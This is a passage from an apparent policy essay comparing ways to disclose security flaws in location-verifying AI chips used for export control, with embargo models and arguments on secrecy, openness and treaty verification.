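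Someone with a copied key can put it in an ordinary computer near the location server, and that computer will answer the location checks while the chip runs in another country. The regulator can reject the key the university extracted, but it can't tell which other keys somebody has copied. If all the chips shared one key, this extraction would have ended the scheme. Licensing would be less vulnerable, because a chip that only checks licences needs just the public half of the regulator's key, which isn't secret.

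The table shows who knows about the flaw under each regime, assuming no leaks.

| Regime | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinated disclosure | Group and vendor | Server makers and large customers too | Everyone, including the method | No change |
| Laboratories bound to secrecy | Group and vendor | No change | No change | No change |
| Staged notice | Group, vendor and regulator | Partner governments too | Everyone, without the method | Everyone, including the method |
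| Open design with public bounties | Everyone, without the method | Everyone, including the method | No change | No change |

Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the group reports the flaw to the vendor on day 0 and sets a 90-day deadline. The vendor reproduces the attack by about day 20, then briefs server makers and its largest cloud customers, who need time to plan replacements. Some of the companies briefed may be ones the regulator wants to watch. If one is Chinese, the ministry in Beijing could know by day 32.

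No step in this process involves telling the regulator. The Senate's 2025 wording might require the vendor to do so if it had exported the university's chip under a licence, because it would then have credible information that somebody had tampered with the chip. Under the House wording, it would depend on rules that the department hasn't written. Otherwise, the regulator would learn of the vulnerability when the paper was published, at the same time as smugglers, and would only then begin to arrange inspections.

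In this case, the laboratory that finds the flaw has signed a non-disclosure agreement to get documents and test samples. By day 30 the vendor has confirmed the flaw, rated it moderate because it requires physical access, and scheduled a fix for its next chip. On day 90 the laboratory asks to publish and the vendor refuses. A year later the vendor starts selling the corrected chip, but the regulator still trusts the old ones.

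Keeping the flaw secret works until a chip holder discovers it, and the regulator wouldn't notice, since a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. A law could require vendors to tell the regulator about such flaws, much as the EUCC scheme requires them to tell certification bodies. The regulator could then send inspectors without explaining why. Partner governments would still be relying on reports that could be forged, and would probably be angry if they found out that the regulator had known.

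On day 0 the research group sends a short description of the vulnerability to the vendor and the regulator together, as Roche did with EUCLEAK. By day 14 the regulator has seen a demonstration and no longer accepts signed reports alone from places where smuggling is likely. The regulator tells partner governments on day 30 and warns the public on day 60 that reports from this chip model don't prove location. The group publishes its paper on day 120.

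The regulator could fall back on site audits and company attestations, which the House amendment also allows. If the average site held 5,000 chips, the regulator would have 100 sites to visit. But a sudden wave of inspections would make holders suspect that something was wrong, and some partner governments may want to hide chips of their own. The regulator might also do nothing, especially if it had assured Congress that the chips were secure, so the publication date shouldn't depend on its consent.

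Under open design with public bounties, the vendor publishes the design and sells samples to anyone who wants to attack them, and it pays for successful attacks. On day 1 it announces that a group has extracted a key, and on day 30 the group publishes the method. The regulator can act as early as it could under staged notice, and so can every other government. Smugglers get the method 90 days earlier than under staged notice.

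The main benefit would come before day 0. With the design and samples available, somebody might have found the flaw when the vendor had sold 500 chips instead of 500,000. That depends on the right people looking for flaws and reporting them. Raspberry Pi paid $20,000 per successful attack, but if a governed chip costs $30,000, a smuggler with 1,000 of them has $30 million at stake and could easily outbid the vendor for an attack.

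### How long to keep the method quiet

The embargo model for unpatchable flaws applies to governed chips with one change. Because a chip's holder may prefer it to be flawed, m here is the rate at which regulators stop relying on the chips' reports once they hear of the flaw. As before, r is the rate at which attackers find the flaw themselves, and chips last five years on average (v = 0.2). All these rates are guesses.

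| Regulator's position | m | Best embargo if r = 0.5 | Best embargo if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors ready to go | 12 | 12 days | 3 days |
| Inspections take about half a year to arrange | 2 | 70 days | 17 days |
| Almost no alternative to the chip's reports | 0.2 | 1.4 years | 126 days |

A regulator that has prepared an alternative can accept publication within days or weeks, while one that hasn't will seem to need a long embargo. A finder should set the embargo as if the regulator had prepared competently, as with unhelpful vendors.

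These embargoes apply only to publication. The formula gives a delay because publication informs attackers as well as defenders. Private notice to a regulator that keeps the secret informs only the defender, so delaying it never helps. The regulator should receive it on day 0.

The next table applies the model to the four regimes, with m = 2. It shows how long, on average, the regulator trusts each chip after attackers become able to forge its reports. The last row is a stricter version of staged notice, in which nobody ever publishes.

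| Regime | Months of false trust if r = 0.5 | Months of false trust if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disclosure, everything public on day 90 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Laboratories bound to secrecy, regulator never told | 43 | 55 |
| Staged notice, method public on day 120 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Open design, method public on day 30 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Regulator told on day 0, method never public | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Ordinary disclosure does about as well as publishing everything on day 0, which gives 5.5 months, because the 90 days of secrecy keep the flaw from the regulator as well as from smugglers.

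The comparison is unfair to open design because it begins after the vendor has sold the chips, so it leaves out flaws that open testing might catch before sale. Nobody knows what share of such flaws open testing would catch, but it would have to catch between 28 and 38 percent for open design to match staged notice on average, and between 44 and 78 percent to match permanent silence with an informed regulator.

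The regimes that publish would all look worse if publication brought in many smugglers who could never have found the flaw themselves.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a vulnerability normally protects the people who own the product. But the owners of governed chips include the people the regulator wants to stop, who have the motive and often the money to use a published attack. The regulator can protect itself after a private warning, so publishing the method would mostly teach smugglers how to forge reports. In the model, telling the regulator immediately and never publishing gives the least false trust.

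Secrecy can also help a regulator catch smugglers. If the regulator knows about an attack that smugglers think is unknown, it can inspect sites where the chips' reports look perfect but don't match the electricity use. After publication, careful smugglers would expect this and take precautions.

This argument is strong as long as the regulator learns of the flaw and acts on it. The regime that performs worst in the model is also secret, so outsiders could not tell the two regimes apart. If a vendor failed to report a flaw, or the regulator shelved the report to protect its policy, the public would not know. EUCLEAK went unreported for years even though laboratories had privileged access. Some secrecy rules would also keep out academics who might have found the flaw.

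### The case for openness

The most dangerous attackers on governed AI chips would be states and large companies with their own laboratories. They can buy the chips and the equipment, don't need a published paper to find a flaw, and won't announce what they find. Keeping flaws secret protects better against small smugglers, but they are less able to gather enough chips to train a leading model. Openness lets outsiders check whether a regulator acted on a warning, and it helps the vendor find flaws before it has sold half a million chips.

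One argument about treaties is that rival states will trust only chips they can test. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models and to accept signed reports from each other's chips, Chinese officials would worry that an American chip sent more data to the United States than the treaty allowed, or contained a hidden off-switch. American officials would worry that a Chinese chip could be made to underreport its activity. Neither side would accept a certificate from the other's laboratory, so each would want the chip's design, samples from ordinary production and permission to attack them.

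The strongest reason to prefer public testing for chips that support a treaty is that independent teams might find a flaw that one government would otherwise hide, and tell both sides. The two governments could instead test each other's chips privately, without telling smugglers anything. But a government that found a flaw this way would know how to cheat, and would have every reason to report that the chip passed. A treaty could require it to disclose everything it found, but the other side couldn't verify that it had. This concern applies much less to chips that only help one country enforce its own export rules.

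Testing samples wouldn't be conclusive either, because a factory could build the tested design for the inspectors and a slightly different one for everyone else. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined threats from design through to manufacturing and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Inspectors would at least have to choose their samples at random from chips already in use.

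Staged notice and open design can also be combined. A vendor could publish the design and pay for attacks from the start, while whoever finds a flaw tells the regulators on day 0 and withholds the method until a fixed date. For chips under a treaty, every government that relies on them would have to be told of the flaw on the same day, since a government that knew first could exploit it before the others stopped trusting the chips' reports.
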